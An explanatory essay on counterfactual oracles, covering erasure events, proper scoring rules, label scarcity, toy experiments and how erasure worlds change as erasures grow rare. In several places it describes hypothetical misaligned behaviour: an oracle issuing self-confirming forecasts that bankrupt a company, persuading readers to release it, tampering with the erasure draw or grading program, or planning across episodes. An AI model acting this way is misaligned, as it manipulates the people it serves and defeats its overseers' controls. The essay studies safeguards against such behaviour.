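# Training and testing an AI predictor on worlds where its answers are withheld

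## What an erasure event is and why rarity causes trouble

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. This restriction is a common idea for using a very capable system without letting it act on the world directly. The oracle can still affect the world indirectly, because people read its answers and act differently as a result. A counterfactual oracle is meant to have no reward for exploiting this influence, because its operators score an answer only when nobody sees it. It therefore predicts what would happen if its answer went unread.

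Erasure events have to be rare, since a hidden answer helps no one. But they provide the only direct evidence of what happens when an answer goes unread, so the predictor needs them to learn its job, even though its operators would like to avoid them.

### A forecast that moves the profit

Suppose investors trust an oracle that forecasts a company's profit for next year. In this invented example, the company would earn 6 million on average, with a standard deviation of 2 million, if investors saw no forecast. But investors react to what they read. A high forecast brings in orders and cheap credit, so a forecast of o million leads to an average profit of 2 + 0.8 × o million, with the same standard deviation. A forecast of zero instead scares lenders into calling in their loans, and the company folds with a profit of exactly zero.

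With these numbers, a forecast of 10 comes true on average and a forecast of 0 comes true exactly. Both are self-confirming predictions, meaning they come true because people saw them. If the operators reward accuracy, for example by penalising the squared error, the forecast of 10 has an expected penalty of 4 because the profit still varies around its average. The forecast of 0 has no penalty, so the predictor scores best by giving the forecast that bankrupts the company.

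*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same case, in which a system predicts that a stock will be worth nothing within a week and receives full reward when the company collapses. The incentive can do harm even if the prediction does not come true so directly. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle scored on accuracy gains from anything that makes the world more predictable.

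### The remedy, step by step

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, a paper he revised with Xavier O'Rorke in 2018, starts from a harsher version of the problem. He assumes an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, and some argument that would persuade its reader to release it, after which it could collect the maximum reward. His counterfactual design works like this:

1. The questioner specifies a quantity F, precisely enough that a program can later look up its value in a source chosen in advance.
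2. The oracle produces an answer o. The machine stores it and shows it to no one.
3. A random draw settles whether an erasure event, E, happens. The probability of E is the erasure rate, ε.
4. If E happens, the answer never leaves the machine. The program waits until F has a value, compares that value with o, pays the oracle its score, and the episode ends.
5. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero at once and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

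An episode is one question, from asking to payment. It is erased if the answer stayed hidden and read if people saw it. The erasure world is what happens after an answer is erased. In that world, investors trade without the forecast, lenders stay confident or lose confidence for other reasons, and the forecast doesn't affect what the company earns.

In a read episode, the oracle can gain no more reward by the time anyone sees its answer, so an answer that wrecks the company or talks its reader into something foolish earns no more reward than any other. This works only if the oracle cares about nothing beyond the current episode. A commenter under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the design, asked whether this simply assumed a cooperative AI. An oracle with longer plans could give the same manipulative answer to every question and wait for someone to read it. Armstrong replied that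 designers choose the reward and can, in theory, define it over single episodes. That is a fair reply about the reward, but it doesn't settle whether a trained system will end up caring only about that reward.

The oracle must also be unable to manipulate the draw. Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, suggested using a chaotic physical process or the recorded but still unrevealed result of a past process. The hiding must also be complete. If several firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the same market and draw their own random numbers, hiding the answer at one firm leaves the other firms' answers visible, and the oracles may learn from one another's influence on prices. A commenter raised this case under Wei Dai's (2019) post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In the post, Wei Dai held that an oracle could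 not cheat if a secure program only measured the distance between its answer and the outcome. He changed his mind in the discussion after Alex Turner objected that the scoring program is a physical system in the same world as the oracle.

### Why the best answer is the expected outcome without readers

Armstrong writes the reward for one episode as

R = I_E · S(F, o)

R is the reward. I_E is 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it does not. F is the quantity in question, here the profit, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true expectation.

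The squared error with a minus sign in front is such a rule: S(F, o) = −(F − o)². To see why, write μ for E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. (The letter E does double duty in this notation. Before a bracket it means "expected value", and after the bar it names the erasure event.) The expected score in an erased episode is then

E[S(F, o) | E] = −Var(F | E) − (μ − o)²

No forecast can remove the variance. The answer affects only the last term, which is zero when o equals μ and lowers the score otherwise. So the oracle does best by answering μ, which is 6 million in the example.

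That derivation needs μ and the variance to stay put while o varies. In an erased episode they do, because nobody has seen o. In a read episode they move with it, and the ranking of answers comes out quite differently:

| Answer (millions) | Average profit if people read it | Expected squared error if read | Expected squared error if erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 4.64 | 4 |
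| 10 | 10 | 4 | 20 |

The answer of 6 ranks last of the three when the operators score read episodes and first when they score erased ones. It is also slightly wrong for the people who read it, because reading it raises the average profit to 6.8. A counterfactual oracle does not forecast the world its readers are in, so they have to keep that in mind when they use the answer.

Squared error is one member of a large family. For any strictly convex, differentiable function g, Armstrong gives the rule

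S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

The expected score in an erased episode is g(o) + (μ − o) · g′(o), which is the height at μ of the tangent line to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact, so the expected score is again highest when o = μ.

Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule plus a term F². Armstrong treats the two rules as interchangeable because the oracle has no influence over F², but this is true only under erasure. If the operators scored episodes in which they read the answer, the plain squared error would favour bankrupting the company, while the version with F² would give a higher score to a forecast of 10 than to 0, and a higher one still to 20. Properness protects against misreporting only where the answer cannot affect the outcome, which erasure ensures.

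The format can handle more than a single profit figure. F can be an indicator of some event, in which case the best answer is the event's probability given erasure. One erasure can also be used to score several questions at once, with the reward equal to the sum of their scores.

### Having the incentive and having the data

The erasure rate does not appear in the formula for R, but it appears as soon as one takes the expected reward over both kinds of episode:

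E[R] = ε · E[S(F, o) | E]

Read episodes contribute zero. The factor ε shrinks the expected reward of every possible answer by the same proportion, so it cannot change which answer is best. One erasure in ten and one in a billion give the same optimum. Only at exactly zero does the rule go silent, because then every answer earns nothing. (The size of ε would matter to an oracle that could tamper with the draw. Negative squared error makes an erased episode pay less than a read one, which is a reason to prevent erasures. A rule with positive scores is a reason to cause them.)

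So an ideal reasoner, one that knows the reward rule and has a good model of the world, has the right incentive at any erasure rate above zero. It can work out E(F | E) like any other conditional expectation, by supposing that the forecast never arrives and using what it knows about the company, its customers and its lenders to infer what would follow. It can do this even if no erasure has ever happened or ever will.

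Everitt and colleagues analyse agents of roughly this kind. In their diagrams of what influences what, they assume that the agent "knows" the framework it operates in, either because designers built it for that framework or because earlier training prepared it. Under that assumption, the agent has no incentive to steer the actual world, since the actual world no longer affects its reward. Armstrong's presentation is similar. In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, he describes the designers giving the oracle its reward, and mentions training as something to do "if we need to".

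With machine learning, erasures do need to happen. A system that learns from examples adjusts itself to recorded outcomes, so a formula with a tiny ε in front of it teaches it nothing until an erasure occurs. The recorded outcome against which a prediction is scored, and from which the predictor learns, is called its label. Episodes in which someone reads the answer also have outcomes, but the predictor shouldn't learn from them, because the answer may have helped to produce them. In Wei Dai's translation of the design into ordinary machine-learning terms, an erasure is the random selection of an episode for training, with a label that the oracle's answer did not influence. ε therefore determines how often the predictor gets a training example. At one erasure per thousand questions and ten questions a day, a label arrives on average every hundred days.

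Wei Dai lists among the unsolved problems that training may not produce a model with the aim its designers intended, which is to minimize error on the current question, given that the question is one selected for training. The ideal reasoner has that aim by assumption, but a trained predictor has whatever aim its examples and training method instil. When erasures are rare, there are few examples from which it can learn the intended aim.

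### What goes wrong when erasures are rare

The most obvious problem is the shortage of labels, which is worse than the raw count suggests because the few labels may not cover every kind of question. A predictor with ten labels, all from quiet quarters at large manufacturers, has no erased example of a small bank in a crisis. Statisticians say there is overlap when every kind of case has some chance of occurring both with and without a treatment, which here is people reading the answer. If the draw applies to every question, any positive erasure rate gives overlap in principle, but a record with only a handful of erasures will still have no erased case for many kinds of question. Operators will also be tempted to exempt their most urgent questions from the draw, which would remove overlap for those questions.

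The erasure worlds a predictor learned from may also differ from the ones it has to predict. This kind of difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it is used on is called distribution shift. Paul Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes how it ordinarily arises. People collect data, train a system and deploy it, and the data grow less relevant as the world changes. He proposes choosing the training questions at random. If any question may be chosen, and the draw comes after the system has answered, then nothing available to the system when it answers distinguishes training from use, so good behaviour in training should carry over to use.

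That argument holds for the questions at a given time and rate, but the erasure world itself changes as the rate falls. People who lose one forecast in ten have a routine for it, whereas people who lose one in a million probably think that something has broken, and the oracle must predict what they do next. Christiano objected early on, in a reply to Armstrong's 2015 post, that the behaviour of such agents depends heavily on what humans do in extremely improbable cases. He added that conditioning on very improbable events can lead a reasoner to strange beliefs, so in his view the erasure probability cannot safely go below some minimum. Both problems affect the ideal reasoner as well as the learner. At any positive rate, the ideal reasoner still has the correct incentive, which is to describe the erasure world accurately, but an accurate description of a very odd world may be of little use.

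Finally, there may be no outcome to check the answer against. If the draw comes out "read", the erasure world for that question never happens. An investor who reads a profit forecast of 6 million and then sees the company earn 7 million cannot tell whether the forecast was right, because that depends on how much the forecast itself added to the profit, which only a comparison with erased episodes could measure directly. The operators can still check the predictor on similar questions whose answers were erased if the erasure rate is moderate, but if it is very small, the system's entire working life may pass without one erased episode.

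## Running erasures and learning from the few that occur

Operators who expect only a handful of erasures a year can't afford to waste one, and there are several easy ways to do so.

### The procedure in order

Besides following the steps set out earlier, the operators decide before asking a question when to look up the result and what the program should record if the source publishes nothing. The predictor learns to forecast whatever the source reports, so the choice of source matters as much as the wording of the question. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* leaves open, among other problems, that a predictor might expect a hostile group to gain control of its training data and give answers that benefit this group. The machine stores its answer before the random draw that decides whether to withhold it. In *Counterfactual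 oversight vs. training data*, Christiano requires that the learner be unable to predict the draw. He would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographically secure random numbers for this, though he wants to know that a very robust method exists. After an erasure the answer stays sealed, but the question can remain public. Wei Dai notes that people may look at the question to produce the label, as long as the answer doesn't influence them. While the operators wait for the question to resolve, they don't ask it again, and they carry out any action it presupposes. Once the answer has been scored, the training program updates the predictor.

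People disagree about whether the predictor should receive a reward of zero or no feedback after an episode in which its answer is read, and the right choice depends on how the predictor learns.

### Re-asked questions and untried treatments

Operators whose answer has just been erased will want to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warn against this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a version of the paper that set out the design. Suppose E₁ is the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E₂ is the erasure of a second oracle's answer to the same question. The operators want to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when both answers are erased. But the first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), and if the second answer is usually not erased, this mostly reflects what happens when people read the second oracle's forecast.

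The profit example from the previous section shows how large the damage can be. There the company earns 6 million on average without a forecast and 2 + 0.8 × o million after a forecast of o. Suppose that investors still get the predictor's answer in a share λ of the episodes that count as erased, either through a leak or because the operators asked the same predictor again. The labels then average (1 − λ) · 6 + λ · (2 + 0.8 · o), and a predictor that learns from them settles where its answer equals this average:

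o = (6 − 4λ) / (1 − 0.8λ)

With no leaks and no re-asking, the predictor settles at 6. If the answer leaks in one erased episode out of ten, it settles only slightly higher, at 6.1. But if the operators ask again after every erasure, λ is 1 − ε, because the second answer is erased as often as the first. The predictor then settles at 8.6 when the erasure rate is 10%, and at 9.98 when it is 0.1%, almost exactly the self-confirming forecast of 10. Re-asking therefore does the most harm when erasures are rarest, when people are also least prepared to go without an answer.

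Re-asking doesn't always do harm. If a project will succeed unless someone predicts its failure, both oracles forecast success and the label is the same either way. But a lower erasure rate would give the operators everything that re-asking does. Two tries at an erasure rate of 10% leave a question unanswered 1% of the time and produce a clean label 1% of the time, the same as a single try at a rate of 1%.

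Questions about actions can also go wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Suppose a drug helps 60% of the patients who take it, but doctors who get no forecast prescribe it to only one patient in five. If the program records "recovered on the drug, yes or no", then 100 erased episodes contain 20 treated patients and 12 recoveries. A perfectly calibrated oracle will answer 12%, and a doctor who reads that will think the drug is nearly useless.

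The operators could score only the patients who took the drug, but this would leave them with 20 labels instead of 100, and the doctors may have given the drug to the sickest patients. They can avoid both problems by committing, before the draw, to give the drug whenever the answer is erased. The drawback is that they then treat people without the advice the oracle exists to provide.

### Why erased episodes are a fair sample

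An unpredictable draw leaves no noticeable difference between training and use. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee, and the proof takes one line. Let X stand for everything settled before the draw, including the question, the circumstances and the predictor's answer. The probability of an erasure is ε whatever X happens to be, so Bayes' rule gives

P(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / P(E) = ε · P(X) / ε = P(X)

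Erased episodes therefore contain, on average, the same mix of questions and answers as all episodes. The draw is also independent of the profit the company would have earned had the forecast stayed hidden, which nobody can observe in an episode where the forecast was read. So the average error over the erased episodes is an unbiased estimate of the average error the predictor would have made if every answer had stayed hidden. Randomised medical trials depend on the same reasoning.

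Wei Dai's translation of the design into machine-learning terms combines this random selection with two other ordinary parts. One is supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples. The other is online learning, which means that training never stops, so the predictor can eventually adjust when the world changes. For a builder, the main attraction is that a label carries more information than a reward, which shows only how well one answer did. If the profit turns out to be 6.3 million, the training program can calculate that an answer of 9 million was 2.7 million too high, and it can also score every other answer the predictor might have given.

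The guarantee is about average behaviour, which matters a good deal when erasures are few. If a kind of question makes up 5% of the total, there is a 60% chance that ten erased episodes will include none of that kind. If the predictor gives a disastrous answer once in a million questions and the erasure rate is 0.1%, that answer has a 99.9% chance of reaching its readers. Christiano's conclusion that good behaviour in training carries over to use is right about typical behaviour, but a short record of erasures can't rule out a rare disaster.

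It also doesn't protect anyone while the predictor is adjusting to a change. Wei Dai warns that a predictor built with current techniques might perform very badly during this period, "possibly in a malign way". At one label every hundred days, as in the earlier example, ten new labels take almost three years to arrive.

Random selection also leaves a feedback loop in place. The answers people read this year change which companies they ask about next year, and so change later labels, including those from erased episodes. Hiding an answer removes its influence on its own label but not the influence of earlier answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes ruling out such loops altogether by training a predictor on a fixed dataset, with a training process that depends only on the data and prior assumptions, so that nothing that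 happens after deployment feeds back into it. Such a predictor has no erasures to learn from, so its operators need another way to notice if the world drifts away from the dataset.

Two predictors can behave identically in every erased episode and have different objectives. In the discussion under his post, Wei Dai distinguished a system that minimises the actual distance between its answer and the label from one that minimises the number the grading program outputs. Only the second would tamper with the grader, and erasures would not reveal the difference until it did so. He then noticed that even the first might try to change the label. He decided that we want a system that minimises the distance while assuming it has no influence on the label, and he called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

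The update rule also matters. A commenter named Ofer described a training method that completely scrambles a network after each failure and leaves it alone after each success. If it runs for long enough, this method ends up with networks that do well in all future episodes, including any networks that arrange their future successes in advance. Wei Dai replied that gradient descent should discourage such arranging, because it adjusts a network a little in the direction that would have reduced its error on the current episode. Ofer agreed, but thought his worry still applied to evolutionary methods. That seems a good reason to use gradient descent for the updates. However, another commenter, Evan Hubinger, thought far-sighted systems might emerge anyway if they are simpler for training to find.

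### Zero reward or no update

Early readers of the paper disagreed about how the zero reward in read episodes would affect a system that learns from its rewards. One critic feared that, with a small ε, misleading zeros would fill the predictor's record and prevent it from ever learning anything. Another reader asked why the operators couldn't skip the update after a read episode. The critic agreed that this would work, but had understood Armstrong to think that zeros were equivalent to skipping the update, or would at worst slow learning.

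Which of them is right depends on the learner. Take first a training program that knows the scoring rule and works out how the reward would change if the answer changed slightly. In a read episode the reward is zero whatever the answer, so this change is zero too, and the program leaves the predictor as it is. Here zero reward and skipping are the same thing. Averaged over all episodes, with the squared-error score and with μ for the expected outcome under erasure, the learning signal is

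dE[R]/do = ε · dE[S(F, o) | E]/do = 2ε(μ − o)

The best answer is still μ at any positive erasure rate ε, but the average signal shrinks in proportion to ε. If each erasure moves the answer by η times the signal it provides, the expected distance from μ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηε per question. Halving that distance takes about 0.35/(ηε) questions, so a rate of 0.1% requires a hundred times as many questions as a rate of 10%. Skipping doesn't help, because labels arrive no faster. Larger steps help only up to a point, because they make the answer jump around with the noise in each label.

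The critic's fear makes more sense for a learner that sees only questions, answers and rewards, and keeps a running average of what each answer has earned. Every answer that is read earns zero, which is the highest possible reward under a negative squared-error score, so every read answer looks perfect. Suppose such a learner tries each whole number of millions from 0 to 10 million fifty times, at an erasure rate of 0.1%. More likely than not, none of these 550 questions has an erasure, and all eleven answers keep a perfect average of zero. If one erasure does occur, the answer being tried gets a penalty and the learner avoids it from then on, even if it was the correct answer of 6 million. With a scoring rule that gives positive values, the learner makes the opposite mistake and favors an answer because it was erased.

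With enough data, the averages come out in the right order, but the gap between them is tiny. In erased episodes, the expected scores for answers of 6 and 10 are −4 and −20. If 0.1% of episodes are erased and the average includes the zeros from read episodes, that gap of 16 shrinks to 0.016. The zeros also add noise, because the reward then depends on whether the episode was erased as well as on the profit. If profits follow a bell curve, including the zeros means it takes about 2.3 times as many questions to tell these two answers apart. So this kind of learner should skip read episodes, while for the other kind it makes no difference.

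Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error from rewards, have since studied missing rewards as a separate problem. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that earns a reward for every action but sees it only when a separate process, the monitor, shows it. They give an unseen reward its own symbol instead of a zero, because the agent should not conclude from a missing reward that all behaviour is equally good. In their example, a household robot that spills water while its owner is out has still done something wrong, even though it sees no reward.

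Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested both options from the dispute on a simulated robot that waters plants in a ten-by-ten grid. The robot earns +1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one, but doesn't always see these rewards. Both counting unseen rewards as zero and discarding those samples could produce sub-optimal behaviour. A neural network that learned to estimate the missing rewards brought the robot close to optimal behaviour in some environments.

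Skipping leaves a fair sample here because the erasure draw ignores both the question and the answer. In monitored problems, the chance of seeing a reward can depend on where the agent is and what it does, so discarding samples may leave a skewed selection. Operators who exempt some questions from the draw would create the same problem. They might then be tempted to estimate the missing rewards with a network, as the robot did, but Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that the network could extrapolate wrongly from situations with visible rewards to situations without them. To make the robot more cautious, they trained many reward estimators and chose behaviour that did well according to the most pessimistic few.

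They also describe an extreme case in which the agent never sees any reward. The literature calls such a problem "hopeless", since any behaviour at all might be the best one. An oracle that learned only from its own erasures would be in this position at a rate of zero. (Christiano has further reasons for keeping the rate above zero, which bear on how to choose it.)

### Two toy experiments

Only two published experiments seem to have trained a counterfactual oracle as such. Both are several years old and use very small learners.

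In the first, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company number i earns 26 − i, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If people see it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the network predicted. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if people see a prediction of 6. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those but not in read episodes.

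The size of the remaining error follows from the set-up. Write b for a company's profit without a prediction. A perfect counterfactual predictor answers b, the company then earns 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b, and the prediction is too low by 0.3b. The average of b² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error in read episodes is

0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1

or a typical miss of about 4.4. For the largest company, the network predicts 25 and the profit is 32.5. This agrees with the plot in the paper, where the read error doesn't tend to zero, and no amount of further training would remove it. Even so, learning about erased episodes makes the network more useful to its readers. A network that answered 0 for every company would have a read error of about 104, because the companies would earn 0.7b.

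Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to any question of the form "how likely is the event, assuming the answer is deleted?" because readers want a forecast of the world they are in. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption is false, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a different world. He proposes that an oracle report a range instead, and shows that in simple cases this range runs from the baseline without information to the self-fulfilling value reached by asking repeatedly. In the companies experiment, the self-fulfilling prediction solves o = 0.7b + 0.6o, which gives 1.75b. If the same result carries over, a company with a baseline of 6 would get a range from 6 to 10.5. Erasures could supply the lower end of the range. The upper end requires a model of how people react to every answer they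 might read, which erased episodes contain no information about.

Armstrong ran the second experiment in 2019, with an even simpler learner. At each turn the oracle outputs a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome depends on the number people see. With probability 1/10, an erasure replaces the oracle's number with 0, and the outcome then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The counterfactual oracle outputs the average of the outcomes it has seen in erased turns, which soon settles near 1.

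Armstrong reports that the oracle's loss converges to zero, but he plots (o − 1)², which leaves out the variance of the outcomes. The expected squared error against actual outcomes is 1 in erased turns and can't go lower. In read turns it is 2, because people who see a prediction of 1 produce outcomes with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The prediction is 1 below that mean, which adds 1 to the expected squared error.

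Another design applied the same averaging rule to the outcomes of all turns, with no erasures. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 turns each, 69.3% settled at a self-confirming prediction of 4, with a mean squared error of 16. The remaining 30.7% got stuck at −5, the lowest number allowed, with an error of 9. A different design tried 101 numbers and repeated the one with the smallest error for the rest of the run. That number was 2.5, which Armstrong had planted to represent hacking the set-up or tricking a human. The counterfactual oracle used the same rule as the first of these designs, and avoided both failures only because it averaged the outcomes of erasure episodes instead.

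### How many labels a given rate produces

Neither experiment tests what happens when erasures are rare. Armstrong and O'Rourke plot their network's error against the number of erased episodes. The network learns only from those episodes, so the curve would look the same at any erasure rate. Armstrong's second experiment uses a rate of 10% throughout. But both experiments are simple enough that one can work out the effect of a lower rate by hand.

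In the second experiment, outcomes have a variance of 1, so the average of n erased outcomes has a standard error of 1/√n. The expected number of erasures in 10,000 turns is 10,000 × ε, and the chance of having none is (1 − ε)^10,000. In the first experiment, the network's input is a list of 26 numbers, with a 1 in the company's position and a 0 everywhere else. This list doesn't make any company resemble another, so the network has no basis for predicting a company it has never seen. If each question is about a randomly chosen company, it takes an average of 26 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/26), or about 100, erasures to see every company at least once.

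| Erasure rate | Expected labels in 10,000 turns | Standard error in the second experiment | Chance of no label in 10,000 turns | Questions needed to see all 26 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.03 | practically none | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 | practically none | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.3 | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1, with a single label | 37% | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | usually no estimate | 90% | 10 million |

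These figures assume that the erased outcome is the same at every rate, as it is in both experiments.

Ten labels are much more useful in the second experiment than in the first. In the second, they raise the expected squared error only from 1 to 1.1, because there is just one number to learn. In the first, ten erasures cover eight or nine of the 26 companies, and the network can only guess at the rest. For those, even guessing the overall average, 12.5, gives a mean squared error of about 56. How low the erasure rate can go therefore depends on how many separate things the predictor has to learn from erasures.

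A real predictor would get a better description of each company than its position in a list, and could apply what it learned about one manufacturer to the next. Christiano expects that a sophisticated learner that combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones would need about as much data as one that uses no labels, so he doesn't think the supply of labels is a fundamental obstacle. Neither toy experiment tests this expectation, because neither learner could use unlabelled cases. Pre-training on other data could further reduce the need for labels.

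The design also lets operators learn more from each erasure by attaching several questions to it. If they asked about all 26 toy companies at once, they could observe every company with one erasure. But the toy companies' profits are independent and noiseless, while real companies share an economy, so their outcomes can be correlated. The average of m outcomes with pairwise correlation ρ is as precise as the average of m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent outcomes. For estimating an average, fifty questions under one erasure are therefore worth fewer than five independent labels if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2. People also have to go without all fifty answers at the same time.

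## How erasure worlds change as erasures become rarer

Outside the toy experiments, people decide for themselves what to do when an answer is erased, based partly on how often this has happened before. So the quantity the oracle predicts, E(F | E), changes with ε.

Let h stand for the habits, back-up plans and expectations that people have at the moment of the draw. The draw ignores h, so

E_ε(F | E) = Σ P_ε(h) · E(F | E, h)

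where the sum runs over every possible h, and the subscript ε marks what depends on the erasure rate. A lower rate makes some habits more common and others less so. At any one rate, the erased episodes are still a fair sample of all episodes, but they aren't a sample of what erasures would look like at a different rate. An oracle that learned at 10% and then answers questions at 0.1% has learned the answer to a different question.

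An erasure withholds one answer from people who otherwise get the oracle's answers all the time. The erasure world therefore differs from the world before anyone had an oracle, and the rarer erasures are, the less its people resemble people who never had one.

### Losing the fallback

Suppose an oracle's users maintain their own forecasting method only if at least one of the last 50 answers was erased. With this fallback, a missing answer does no damage and the outcome is 100. Without it, the outcome falls to 80. The chance that all of the last 50 answers arrived is (1 − ε)^50, so the expected outcome when an answer is erased is 100 − 20 · (1 − ε)^50.

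| Erasure rate | Chance that users have a fallback | Expected erased outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 99.9 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 87.9 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 81.0 |

Suppose that users who read an answer also reach 100. A perfectly trained oracle's answer is then 0.1 too low for them at an erasure rate of 10%, and 19 too low at 0.1%. The whole gap comes from the damage done by withholding the answer, which doesn't affect users who read one. If the operators cut the rate from 10% to 0.1% and never updated the oracle, it would go on answering 99.9. That answer would be only 0.1 too low for readers but 18.9 too high for erased episodes, so the oracle would score worse on those episodes than one that had learned to answer 81.

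The average of 87.9 at a rate of 1% doesn't match any episode either, since every label is 100 or 80. If the operators told the predictor how many questions had passed since the last erasure, it could give the right one of these two numbers. This would improve its score but wouldn't help its readers much. At a rate of 0.1%, it would answer 80 about 95% of the time.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI assistance improved performance in the short term, but people did significantly worse once they had to work without it, and were more likely to give up. The paper suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. If so, when a forecast is missing, its users might be unwilling to try as well as out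 of practice.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people could request help from a simulated AI assistant and later had to work without it. Those who had asked for help did worse afterwards. Their later skill was more closely associated with how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than with how often they had asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise treats loss of skill as depending on how people use AI rather than whether they have it. This suggests that the fallback doesn't depend on ε alone. Users who write down their own forecast before they open the oracle's may keep a fallback through a long run without erasures, though neither experiment tested this.

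Field evidence is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced software that flags possible polyps. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

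Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with such software, and found no significant loss of skill after it was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% to 27.2%, though the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. Neither study varied how often doctors had to work without the software, which would correspond to varying the erasure rate.

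A case from computer engineering comes closer. Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes how users of Chubby, an internal service on which other Google systems depend, came to believe that it was more reliable than it was. Google responded with planned outages. The chapter warns that users build on the performance they actually get, whatever the provider has promised. Announcing that one answer in a thousand will go missing is therefore unlikely to keep a fallback alive if users almost never see it happen. (Christiano makes a similar point about human overseers in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, where someone consulted once a century may have forgotten the job.)

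People who lose their oracle are under pressure to find another source of predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that the operators could replace the missing answer with one from a simpler system that produces fixed probabilities. Armstrong's second toy experiment similarly showed people a 0. The oracle is then predicting what will happen when people see the stand-in. In the profit example, where a forecast of o million leads to an average profit of 2 + 0.8 × o million, a stand-in forecast of 5 million gives an average label of 6 million, and a stand-in of 8 million gives 8.4 million. A stand-in of 0 bankrupts the company. Whoever chose the stand-in therefore influences the label, although the oracle no longer does. The result is most informative to a reader when the stand-in is close to the forecast they actually received.

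### Silence with another explanation

An answer can also go missing because a server fails or an intruder blocks it. Suppose that this happens with a small probability δ. The share of silences that are true erasures is then very nearly

ε / (ε + δ)

This share affects what people believe when they get no answer and can affect which outcomes the predictor learns from.

The effect on learning is easier to fix. Imagine a program that treats every unread answer as an erasure. Outages don't strike at random, since they are more likely during a power cut, a cyberattack or a market panic. Suppose the company earns 6 million on average after a true erasure but only 2 million when an outage hides the forecast, because the same crisis hurts its business. With δ at 1 in 100,000, the labels would average as follows:

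| Erasure rate | Share of silences that are true erasures | Average label if every silence counts (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 5.96 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 5.64 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9% | 2.36 |

At the lowest rate, the oracle has mostly learned to forecast crises. The program should therefore record the result of the random draw and use an outcome as a label only if the draw came out "erase". If nobody read the answer because of an outage, the program should not use the outcome. This rule also removes an incentive to produce answers that people don't bother to open. If the program scored every unread answer and scores were positive, such answers could raise the oracle's total score.

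The recorded draw is reliable only if the record hasn't been tampered with. At an erasure rate of 1 in a million, an intruder who writes "erase" into one record in 10 million would supply about 9% of the labels. A signed notice telling users that the silence is a genuine erasure has the same weakness, because users have to weigh the chance of a real erasure against the chance of a forged notice.

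A correct record also doesn't change what people believe when they see no answer. If nobody tells them the result of the draw, then at a rate of 1 in a million they should think a failure is about ten times more likely than an erased episode. Suppose investors would cut the company's profit by 2 million if they were certain of a failure, and by proportionally less if they only suspected one. The average profit in correctly labelled erased episodes is then 5.98 million at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 4.2 million at 1 in a million. The second figure accurately predicts profit in a world where investors suspect an attack. Someone who has received the forecast as usual has no such suspicion and learns little about the company from that figure.

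Armstrong anticipated this reaction in *humans get different counterfactuals*. He considers a signal that turns an AI on and fails to arrive with probability ε. If it doesn't arrive, people might conclude that all their models of the world are wrong and start behaving wildly, or they might feel embarrassed and turn the AI on anyway. He proposes adding an earlier stage that blocks the signal 1% of the time, without letting people know which stage blocked it. When the signal fails, the probability that the earlier stage was responsible is about 1 − 100ε, so people behave as they would after an ordinary one-in-a-hundred event, which is common enough for them to have planned for it.

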